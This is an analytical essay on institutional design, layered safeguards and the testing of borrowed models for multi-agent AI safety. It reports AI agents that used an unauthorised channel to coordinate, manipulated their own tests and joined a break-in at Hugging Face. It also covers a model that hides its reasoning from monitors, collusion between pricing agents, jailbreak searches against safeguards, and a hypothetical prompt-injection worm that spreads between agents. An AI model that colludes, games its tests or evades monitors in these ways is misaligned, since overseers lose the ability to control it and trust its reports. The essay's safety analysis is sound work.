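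In one project, Waites asked for a literature review but supplied only a list of search results. The Composer's first draft invented themes that the papers supposedly shared, and the Corroborator rejected it. After two more attempts, the Composer refused to make up a synthesis and offered four alternatives. The Critic gave this refusal 85 out of 100, enough to pass. The Composer had no instruction to refuse, but the system had access to writing about institutional design, which may have influenced it. Waites reports a similar refusal in an earlier project without that material.

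Waites also reports statistics for 474 projects, but these were not controlled experiments, because they included no comparison with a single agent or with agents that had the same roles and unrestricted access to the sources. The Corroborator judged 52% of 733 documents to contain fabrication. Waites takes the nearly even split as a sign of real quality control, but random verdicts would also split nearly evenly. To find out how often the Corroborator was right, somebody would have to check a sample of the documents independently.

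The 98 projects with complete scores improved by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. But the system normally keeps revising until the Critic gives at least 85, so a project that starts below 85 and finishes must show an improvement, even if the Critic scores at random. Waites acknowledges most of these limits and presents the observations as a reason to run controlled comparisons. The system also drafted the paper that describes it, under Waites's direction.

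### A constitution for an economy of agents

Ruan and Zhang propose a separation of powers that goes much further than separate roles in a writing team. In AgentCity, the rules that agents vote for become smart contracts, which are programs that run on a shared public record called a blockchain. Humans write the constitution, which agents cannot change.

AgentCity's software gives each branch access only to its own functions, so agents do not need to guard their own authority as human officials do. The software also checks a proposed rule against the constitution before the rule takes effect, whereas a human court often has to wait until someone has broken the law. But this check covers only budgets, required abilities, the separation of branches and the order of tasks, so a harmful rule that satisfies all four would pass.

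Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that if each agent serves its own human owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will come to act as people intend. The Cournot market without added rules is a counterexample. The two firms' agents served their owners by dividing the market, which harmed the buyers, who owned neither agent. AgentCity can deal with such cases only if its rules forbid the harm and somebody detects it.

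To test the system, Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment that would put 200 agents through 200 rounds under four arrangements, from no governance to the full constitution. A second experiment would use up to 1,000 agents. They specified in advance which results would count against the system, more explicitly than most proposals based on borrowed models do. For example, they predict that agents without governance will complete fewer than 40% of their projects, and accept that a figure above 60% would mean governance was not needed.

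The design lists its main language model as "selection TBD", so it is a plan for a test and not yet evidence that the constitution works. It also assumes that the agents with official roles are trustworthy, uses simulated human judges, and does not cover dishonest owners or outside attackers. Five agents do collude in votes, but they all submit identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of collusion to detect. Ruan and Zhang leave fuller tests to a companion paper.

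### Penalties without fear or shame

The framework paper *Institutional AI* acknowledges that human institutions rely on more than formal sanctions. People also follow rules out of moral commitment, emotion and concern for their reputation, all of which AI systems may lack. The paper therefore proposes using formal sanctions alone, and predicts that they will work whatever an agent's internal goals are.

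But the equation subtracts $S$ from $u$, so the sanction has to be a loss that the agent's choices take into account. Fines could influence the agents in the Cournot market because they were instructed to maximise profit. An agent whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday might accept any fine and carry on. Suspension may not deter it either if another copy can finish the report.

Ruan and Zhang cite some evidence that agents and people respond differently. In Ostrom's experiments, groups of people who shared a resource achieved 37% of the possible benefit when they could not communicate, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties. Dante (2025) repeated the experiment with five language-model agents. They reached 100% with agreements backed by sanctions but did badly when they could only talk. This fits the idea that promises alone influence such agents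 less than they influence people, but five agents are too few to establish it.

Ostrom and others found that people comply better with rules they have made themselves than with identical rules imposed on them. AgentCity's agents make their own rules, and Ruan and Zhang plan to measure whether this improves compliance, an effect they call the "endogenous compliance premium". But they would compare rules enforced by software with rules in a prompt, so a difference could come from the enforcement rather than from who wrote the rules. To separate the two, they could let one group write its rules and then impose the same rules, with the same enforcement, on a second group.

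The case for AI institutions is stronger when they penalise the people or organisations behind the agents rather than the agents themselves. AgentCity ties every agent to a human owner, who puts down a deposit and can lose it. Törnberg also wants to hold identifiable people or organisations responsible, because an operator can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new name. This approach works only if the owner can correct the agent and the institution can trace harm to its source. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists attribution as an open problem. Ruan and Zhang concede that an owner willing to lose money can keep a harmful agent running until somebody detects it.

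Another reply is to make the forbidden act impossible. A human reviewer who has agreed not to look up an author's name can still do it, but Waites's Critic has no command that opens the sources. Such a limit can be stricter than its human counterpart, and it works whatever the agent's motives are. But the designers must be able to specify the forbidden act in advance, and the software must recognise it. That is feasible for a file transfer but much harder for collusion, because a firm may make 60 units of a good for legitimate reasons.

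Enforcement can also cause problems. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* supports the institutional approach but lists costly enforcement and cascades of punishment as ways a society of agents can fail. If AI agents do the enforcing, their motives matter too. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments with AI agents in official roles and concluded that developers should require integrity before deployment instead of assuming it afterwards.

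### Matched groups under different rules

Members of any institution develop habits and arrangements of their own alongside its formal rules. Törnberg gives an example from July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and organised efforts to manipulate their own tests. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

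Törnberg draws seven principles from the study of human institutions but treats them as hypotheses. To test them, researchers would give different rules to groups of agents that have the same models, tasks and resources. Political scientists can seldom do this with human societies, because countries with different constitutions also differ in wealth and history.

Törnberg would begin with groups of AI agents that do scientific research. One group might have to review other agents' papers before publishing its own, while a matched group reviewed only voluntarily. Researchers could plant known errors in the papers and count how many each group caught. They would measure obedience to human-set limits separately, because a rule that produces better science might also make the agents harder to control. Törnberg already runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that puts five of the principles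 into practice, but a single journal does not provide a matched comparison. Researchers could also run such tests in *House Rules*, a simulated market where they can vary how agents earn points and whether agents can review trades.

Even with matched groups, language models may recognise an experiment and reproduce the textbook result, because their training data includes a great deal about shared pastures and price-fixing. Critics suspected this in the naming game. Researchers could reduce the risk by describing the task in unfamiliar terms. They would also have to repeat the comparison with new models, since an institution that works for one generation of agents may not work for the next.

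Agents also differ from people in that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and the same method could measure this difference. Human reviewers have at least partly independent training and experience, so agreement among three of them is usually stronger evidence than one person's opinion repeated three times. Törnberg proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgment before the reviewers see one another's. Waites relies on giving each role different information. That should help with errors that come from what an agent has seen, but less with errors that come from its training, and every agent in Waites's system came from the same model family.

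In the Cournot market with no rules, pairs of firms that ran on the same model had an average collusion score of 2.98, against 3.22 for mixed pairs. It is some reassurance that copies did not collude more readily, but this result does not show whether they make the same mistakes. Researchers could test for shared mistakes by giving the same documents, with the same planted errors, to a team of copies and a team of different but equally accurate models. If the team of copies as a whole missed many more errors, designers could not count each additional copy as another independent reviewer.

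## Do layers of protection add up for AI as they do in nuclear power?

A safeguard adds little protection if it fails whenever the others do, as when a reviewer repeats its colleagues' mistakes. Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. In a typical nuclear plant, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a concrete building encloses the vessel. Operators also watch for faults and keep emergency plans in case all these barriers fail. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means having several protections so that a system can stay safe even if some fail.

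The best-known image of layered protection is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from mistakes made on the day of the accident, and others from decisions made years earlier, such as a bad design or poor training.

AI developers now describe their own safeguards as layers of protection. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it draws on the layered approaches of aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, so that an incident would require every layer to fail. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model in 2026 and then rebuilt the model's safety system "around defense in depth". Anthropic planned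 four layers against misuse of its models for weapons of mass destruction, each designed to catch what the earlier layers missed. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) of Google DeepMind also use the term "defense in depth", for a plan that relies first on training agents to be safe and then on security measures in case that training has failed.

### One in ten billion, or one in ten

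Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much layers can add. Suppose a developer has ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability

$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001$$

or once in ten billion. A single technique that failed only 1% of the time would be far worse, although it is ten times as reliable as any of the ten. But if the ten techniques always fail on the same occasions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them are useless.

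Real safeguards usually fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe the middle ground with a number called the beta factor, $\beta$, the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause that defeats every layer at once. If each of $n$ layers fails with probability $p$, the probability that they all fail is approximately

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n$$

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With $p = 0.1$, even a small $\beta$ makes a large difference.

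| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.00% |

Three layers with $\beta = 0.1$ fail together more than ten times as often as three independent ones. Adding seven more layers hardly helps, because the common cause makes them fail too. To get the risk below one in 10,000 with layers like these, a developer would need $\beta$ to be below 0.001, however many layers there were.

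In the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a common cause, the tsunami, left 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators unusable. All 13 were on the same stretch of coast. Nuclear engineers can estimate $\beta$ for pumps and generators from many years of failure records. If someone instead chose $\beta$ after seeing how often a set of AI safeguards had failed, the formula would fit any result between full independence and complete overlap.

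### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Developers have no comparable records of the failures that worry them most, so Dung and Mai used judgement. They took seven techniques for making AI systems safe through training or design, and asked which of seven conditions could plausibly defeat each one.

Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker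 AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.

The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts, where "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Sudden jump in ability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Training generalises badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
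| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three cheap techniques share five of the seven failure conditions, so combining them would add little protection against those five. For example, a model that pretended to be aligned during training might fool human raters, AI raters and a weaker supervisor. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining those two. They think a less reliable technique that fails under different conditions is often worth more than a better one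 that fails when the others do.

This is a useful way to look for common causes, but the amount of overlap depends partly on how Dung and Mai chose the conditions. They deliberately picked general ones that they expected to affect many techniques. A list of narrower faults, such as tired human raters or a badly written debate protocol, would have given the table far fewer shared entries.

The table also has no probabilities, so nobody can calculate $\beta$ from it. Two techniques that share one very unlikely failure condition may protect better than two that share none but often fail separately. The first column describes a different kind of failure from the others, because a technique that costs too much goes unused and adds no layer of protection.

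Some verdicts are also uncertain because the paper's table and text disagree. The table does not count deception or collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but the text says that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, and it can no longer be recommended for having among the fewest, which was one of the reasons given. The text and table also differ on Scientist AI, and Dung and Mai's discussion leaves out one of representation engineering's two weaknesses.

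Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect experiments to revise it. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which developers' layered defences rely on heavily. Researchers have started to measure how often layers of these kinds fail together.

### Two judges and a list of rules

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested layers that check an agent's actions before they run. One layer was a list of 174 text patterns that matched dangerous commands, and the others were four language models acting as judges. Yang gave them 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked, and counted how often the layers let the same dangerous action through.

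| Pair of layers | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and each missed about half of the actions that the other missed. This overlap corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.46 in the common-cause formula. A third judge from the same company caught only three of the 29 actions that both of the first two had missed.

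Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

where $P$ is the share of dangerous actions that every layer missed and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges were worth about 1.3 layers, while the rules and one judge were worth about 2.1. Using judges from different companies did not reliably help.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much protection it added to the other layers. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules' own miss rate fell by a fifth, but every set of three judges had already caught the additional actions, which were easy for judges to detect.

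These results support mixing different kinds of safeguard, but they do not show that rules and judges are independent. Yang set a statistical standard for independence before collecting the final data, and no pair of safeguards met it. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set from a field they did not cover. No one in the experiment tried to get past the layers on purpose. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and would then only need to fool the judge.

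### Hard cases

Layers can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are easy and no judge misses them, while each judge misses 20% of the rest. Each judge then misses 10% overall. If two judges err independently on the hard cases, they both miss $0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 2\%$ of all dangerous actions, twice the $0.1^2 = 1\%$ we would expect from their overall rates. Yang estimated that differences in difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap between judges, depending on how difficulty was measured.

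Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, faced the same problem when they tested seven safeguards that are meant to stop a language model from answering harmful requests. They express overlap as a correlation $\rho$. For two layers that fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same inputs, the probability that both fail is exactly

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

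Yang's two judges, for example, have a $\rho$ of about 0.43.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated search to find ways past each safeguard separately, then compared which harmful requests had succeeded. The correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding one unusually strong safeguard. These correlations don't by themselves show a shared weakness, because two runs of the same search against a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and allowing for this removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. The experiment could not show that any pair of safeguards shared a flaw specific to that pair.

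The unusually strong safeguard was a separate model trained to recognise harmful text. It cut the search's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no detectable difference. But the same safeguard let 19% of a second kind of attack through. So even $p$, the failure rate of a single layer, depends on the attack, and a developer cannot measure it once and put it into a formula.

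Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards together. Wherever they had enough data to compare, the combined system failed more often than they would have estimated from measurements of each layer alone. It also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%. Adding layers always blocks more harmless requests, because each request has to get past every layer. Ten independent layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests would together block $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or almost 10%.

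### When the system looks for the holes

Unlike the pumps and generators in a nuclear plant, which have no goals, a capable AI model might look for a moment when the other safeguards are weak. This difference directly affects the calculation of how much protection the layers provide together.

Suppose training leaves a model with harmful aims 1% of the time, and a monitor misses 5% of the misbehaviour in a test. Multiplying the two gives a 0.05% risk that both protections fail. But the monitor only matters if training has failed, and a model with harmful aims has a reason to hide them. If the monitor misses 60% of deliberately hidden misbehaviour, the risk is 0.6%, twelve times as high. A miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes is therefore the wrong number to use, but developers mostly have data on ordinary mistakes. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events their monitor flagged in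 a million coding tasks did not come from hostile intent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) described a model, GPT-6 Astra, that was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. It sometimes evaded the monitors in tests where OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI calls alignment its main protection and monitoring an additional one, so its main layer of protection improved while a secondary one weakened. That may still be a good trade. But if models get better at both pretending to be aligned and hiding from monitors as they become more capable, then growing capability is a common cause of failure in both layers, and its effect increases with each generation.

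### Must some systems have accidents?

Whether layers prevent accidents is disputed even for nuclear plants. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* identifies two features of such systems: interactive complexity, meaning that the parts affect one another in complicated ways, and tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others.

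Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

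On this view, an extra safeguard can make matters worse because it is one more part that can interact with the rest. Engineers at the Fermi reactor near Detroit had added metal plates as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that seemed to run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They credited constant training, attention to small failures, and redundancy, which lets one person or device cover for another. *HRO 7 NAT and HRO* (2020) presents Perrow's argument as the main counterpoint to this high-reliability theory.

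The evidence has not settled the dispute, partly because each side can explain almost any record. If a complex plant runs for 30 years without an accident, a follower of Perrow can say that the accident has not happened yet, or that the plant was less tightly coupled than it looked. If an organisation famous for reliability has a disaster, its admirers can say that it had stopped behaving like a high-reliability organisation. Sociologists including Andrew Hopkins and Eugene Rosa have complained that the theories are hard to refute. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both theories for narrow definitions and ambiguous key concepts, which make it easier to explain away contrary evidence.

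A stated accident rate can be tested against the record. If a type of plant has serious accidents at random at a rate of $r$ per year, the probability of none in $T$ plant-years is $e^{-rT}$. At one accident per 1,000 plant-years, ten plants would have an 82% chance of running for 20 years without one, so a clean record would be weak evidence against that rate. The chance of 3,000 plant-years without an accident would be only 5%, so after such a record we could reasonably reject the rate. But the claim that an accident will happen sooner or later includes no rate, so no record can count against it.

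Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer, and her colleagues also argue that the older theories confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system of reliable parts can still be dangerous. Suppose an AI agent is moving a customer database, and has deleted the old copy but not yet finished writing the new one. A monitor detects the deletion and stops the agent, as designed. Data are lost, although neither the agent nor the monitor malfunctioned. This accident is hard to fit into the Swiss cheese model because no layer of protection failed.

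### What an AI design inherits

If someone has measured how often two safeguards fail together on the same inputs, that number is correct whichever sociologist is right. The dispute is over whether an accident requires every layer to fail. A developer who says it does is assuming that accidents never arise from layers that work as intended but interact badly. Perrow and Leveson both reject that assumption, though Leveson is more hopeful that engineers can prevent such accidents through design.

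The two theories can also support opposite decisions. Suppose a company is considering an eighth safeguard around its agents. High-reliability research suggests that more redundancy is good, but under Perrow's theory the new part will create new interactions. A designer who cites only one of them has largely chosen the answer in advance. Neither theory is precise enough to predict which effect will be larger for a particular AI system, so the company has to test the whole system with and without the new safeguard. OpenAI says it tests its safeguards both individually and end to end.

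Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. AI developers have a further reason for caution, because the nuclear industry's confidence in its layers rests on long experience with equipment that changes slowly. In Yang's AI experiment, by contrast, Yang requested a particular model for one of the judges, but an earlier version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In most of those batches, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had responded. A company that measured its layers' overlap one month could be running different layers the next without having changed anything itself.

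## How can a borrowed model be tested before a safety architecture relies on it?

Designers often borrow a model while they are still designing safeguards, before a company can measure how those safeguards fail together. They can still test the model before anything important depends on it. A hypothetical design based on the study of epidemics illustrates the steps.

Suppose a company runs 200 AI agents that send one another messages. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, telling any agent that reads it to leak customer records and repeat the instruction in its next messages. An agent that obeys is compromised. An engineer notices that this looks like an epidemic and proposes contact tracing. Whenever a monitor catches a compromised agent, the software suspends every agent that the compromised one has messaged until a person has checked them.

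### From patients to agents

The engineers start by writing down what each part of the epidemic model stands for. A patient becomes a compromised agent, a contact becomes a message, and isolation becomes suspension. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number $R$ for the average number of people whom one patient infects. Here it is the average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises when nobody intervenes. If tracing suspends a share $q$ of those agents before they read the message, the number falls to

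$$r = R(1-q)$$

and the outbreak dies out if $r$ is below 1. With $R = 3$, tracing has to reach more than two-thirds of the agents in time.

The engineers also have to say how they will measure each quantity. They can get $R$ from the message logs of runs without tracing, and $q$ by timing the tracing software. If they inferred $q$ from the size of an outbreak instead, the model would fit every outbreak.

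They then list the disanalogies and note what each would do to the argument.

| Epidemics | Agents | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A virus does not choose its first patient | An attacker can choose the best-connected agent | The average $R$ may be far too low |
| People differ in their resistance | Copies of one model may all obey the same wording | $R$ may vary widely from one wording to another |
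| Patients rarely have secret means of contact | Agents may use a channel that nobody records | Tracing misses those contacts |
| Patients take time to recover | Engineers can restart an agent from a clean copy | Control becomes easier |

An unrecorded channel would defeat the design, and this is a realistic worry because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had found one. The engineers would have to look for such channels before going further. They can deal with the best-connected agents more easily, by measuring $R$ separately for attacks that start from them.

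### A prediction and a plain rival

The epidemic model is only useful if it predicts something that a simpler account does not. One simpler account is that the agents pick up the hidden instruction from documents they all read, and hardly ever from one another. If that is right, tracing messages between agents would achieve very little.

Suppose the engineers measure $R = 3$ and $q = 0.8$, so that $r = 0.6$. If the instruction enters through one agent and spreads by message, the average number of compromised agents should be

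$$1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.6} = 2.5$$

If the rival model is right and agents get the instruction from a shared document rather than from each other's messages, perhaps 30 agents will read and obey it before the monitor catches any of them. The two models' predictions differ enough for 100 trial attacks to show which is more accurate. But the engineers must plant the instruction where a real attacker could put it, such as a shared folder. If they planted it in a single agent's inbox, it could spread only by message, and the test would favor the epidemic model however real attacks spread.

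Before the trials, the testers write down what each result will mean. An average below 4 might count for the model, one above 10 against it, and anything in between as undecided. They also fix the model version, the wording of the attacks and the rule for discarding a run. *Agent Policy-Value Audit* (2026), a study of AI agents that make trading decisions, is a good example to follow. It registered its comparisons in advance and froze every prompt with a digital fingerprint, so that any later edit would show. It compared the agents mainly with a simple trading rule, but also with a single language model that had the same inputs and no division into roles. The planned procedure broke down in 53 of 723 cases, so the study analysed the results both with and without them.

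In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes that anyone who claims to have made AI safer should register their hypotheses, report failures along with successes, match the strength of each claim to the evidence and label conjecture as conjecture. Any major safety claim would also need at least one "hostile" replication, in which an independent team tries to break the result. Navaie's pilot check of ten alignment papers found that nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent check of its central claim.

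These norms come largely from medicine, aviation and other fields where mistakes can kill people, so the case for adopting them rests partly on analogy. Navaie reports that raters who scored eight papers agreed fairly well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That makes the scheme usable, but it doesn't show that papers with high scores are right more often. Researchers could test this by scoring many papers now and counting, some years later, how many of their claims had not been refuted.

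### Taking the borrowed part out

The tracing design may pass its test for reasons unrelated to epidemiology, because suspending agents slows the spread of any instruction, whichever agents the software picks. The engineers therefore need to compare it with a version that suspends the same number of agents at random. If tracing suspends 12 agents after a typical alarm, the random version also suspends 12, with the same monitor, attacks and delays. If, on average, 2.5 agents end up compromised with tracing and 9 with random suspension, tracing makes the group safer. If the two figures are about equal, the company can keep the suspensions and drop the tracing.

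Even if tracing clearly works, the epidemic model could still be wrong, because any engineer might think of following the message logs without it. The model adds the threshold at $r = 1$. To test that, the engineers can slow the tracing until $q$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5. This raises $r$ from 0.6 to 1.5, so attacks that used to die out should now sometimes spread through much of the group. If the damage grows only slightly, tracing works for some other reason, and the company shouldn't use the formula to decide how fast tracing has to be.

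### Analogies inside a safety case

Engineers can record an analogy in a safety case, which is their argument that a system is safe enough. They can also list its defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in that argument. In the tracing example, the case would include the claim that hidden instructions spread between agents through recorded messages. The defeaters would include unrecorded channels and documents that many agents read. Each defeater stays open until somebody finds evidence against it or changes the design.

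Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a fuller example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. They examine the danger of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. They began with Google DeepMind's published safety case for the underlying model, and that safety case relied on a comparison with human employees. One step rests on the statement "AIs are similar to humans in the relevant ways". In the same branch of the argument, they record a doubt, or defeater: "This is an intuitive analogy and not evidence".

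They eventually withdrew a related assumption, that oversight which works on human staff will work equally well on an AI. It had no number attached, and no measurement could have counted against it. As they put it, "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". They replaced it with a claim that can be measured. Testers will plant harmful changes in the company's code, written as if by an adversary who programs at least as well as the best human reviewer and has read all the code. The checks must catch at least a stated share of these changes without raising too many false alarms.

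This cancelled four of the ten defeaters, since all four were objections to the idea that a human reviewer could outdo the agent. But Barrett and colleagues have not yet set the share that the checks must catch, and they mark the evidence for the new checks as still to be gathered. They have turned an untestable analogy into a testable claim, but because RobotCorp is imaginary, someone else will have to test it.

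Every safety case simplifies, which is not always a fault. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls a deliberate inaccuracy that aids understanding a "felicitous falsehood". For example, physicists treat gas molecules as points, though they know molecules have a size, because this makes the behaviour of a thin gas easier to see. Barrett and colleagues distinguish felicitous falsehoods from useful assumptions, which people adopt so they can continue reasoning and which may turn out to be true. A simplification that is neither becomes a defeater. They examined four simplifications in the DeepMind argument, including its use of human stealth in place of AI stealth, and none qualified as a felicitous falsehood. Three lacked evidence, and the fourth was already obsolete.

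They were more lenient with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose argument they also sketched as a safety case. They accepted as true enough that AIs trained by reinforcement learning "should be modelled as having the goal of power-seeking", citing theory and some experiments. Critics of the book dispute that kind of step. The difference in treatment suggests that "true enough" needs a numerical limit, which can be calculated for the tracing design. The epidemic formula treats all agents as equally well connected, which is false. With $r = 0.6$, this simplification does no harm unless the real value is at least two-thirds higher, which would bring it to 1. It fails for an agent whose messages would compromise 20 others, because tracing that reaches 80% of them still leaves four.

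An analogy can also give the person who approves a design a false sense of understanding it. Barrett and colleagues suggest planting an error in the safety case to see whether the approver finds it, or changing one assumption and asking what follows. For example, someone approving contact tracing might be asked what would happen if every agent also read a shared folder. Someone who knew only the epidemic analogy would probably answer that tracing still works. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests like these but have not yet tried them on anyone.

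### What would refute the Scientist AI argument

Few researchers say what evidence would count against their safety proposals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) do so in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* for Scientist AI, their proposed predictor without goals. The name suggests a detached scientist, but the safety argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on that analogy.

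The system has a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor expects that releasing it would make a specified harm noticeably more likely. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the risk of that harm above a set limit in spite of the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which here measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let $s$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. They prove that

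$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times s$$

The proof takes only a few lines. The argument for safety depends on whether $C$ and $s$ are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect $s$ to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. They stress that this figure is illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. A common cause of errors would matter as much here as it does for layers of protection. If one predictor in a million had a single fault that produced all 10,000 errors, $s$ would be at least one in a million.

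They say that finding many dangerous predictors within one narrow band would refute the claim that $s$ is small. To check $C$, they suggest comparing predictors with nearly the same loss to see whether anything available to the training process, such as the direction of its next adjustment, reliably indicates which ones are dangerous. If so, training may be favouring the dangerous ones. They accept that such searches can refute the argument but cannot certify it.

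These conditions are better than none, but still rather loose. The paper does not say how many dangerous predictors would be "many". Nobody can calculate $C$ or $s$ directly, so researchers would have to use a stand-in for dangerousness, and they could argue afterwards about whether it was a good one. A search for dangerous predictors can also show that some exist, but not what share they make up. For a real test, researchers would need to choose the stand-in, the band and the share that would count as a refutation before starting the search.

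### What a clean record can show

Suppose a safeguard gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures falls to about 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. A record with no failures is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with any failure rate up to about $3/n$. A single failure would raise the limit to about $4.7/n$.

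The better of the two guards in the POLIS project had no violations in 384 runs, so Abdullah X's result is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.8%, or one in 128, if the runs were independent and resembled real use. The same rule gives a limit of roughly 30% for Navaie's ten papers without an independent check (Navaie reports 27.8%, from a slightly different formula). If researchers drew 3,000 predictors at random from one of Bengio's bands and found none dangerous, the share of dangerous predictors in that band could still be 0.1%. If training could multiply that figure by 100, the guarantee for predictors in that band would allow a 10% chance of a dangerous one.

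The rates that engineers demand for severe accidents are far lower.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Barrett and colleagues allow RobotCorp a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm, such as a death, and assign a quarter of that risk, 1 in 40,000, to scheming. These limits apply to three months of use, so each trial is a three-month period, not a single task. A company would need 30,000 years of accident-free use to support the scheming limit from its record alone. The last row gives aviation's target for catastrophic failures per flight hour. Navaie cites it only as a "motivating analogy", because AI developers lack the accident statistics and stable equipment that make such a target meaningful in aviation.

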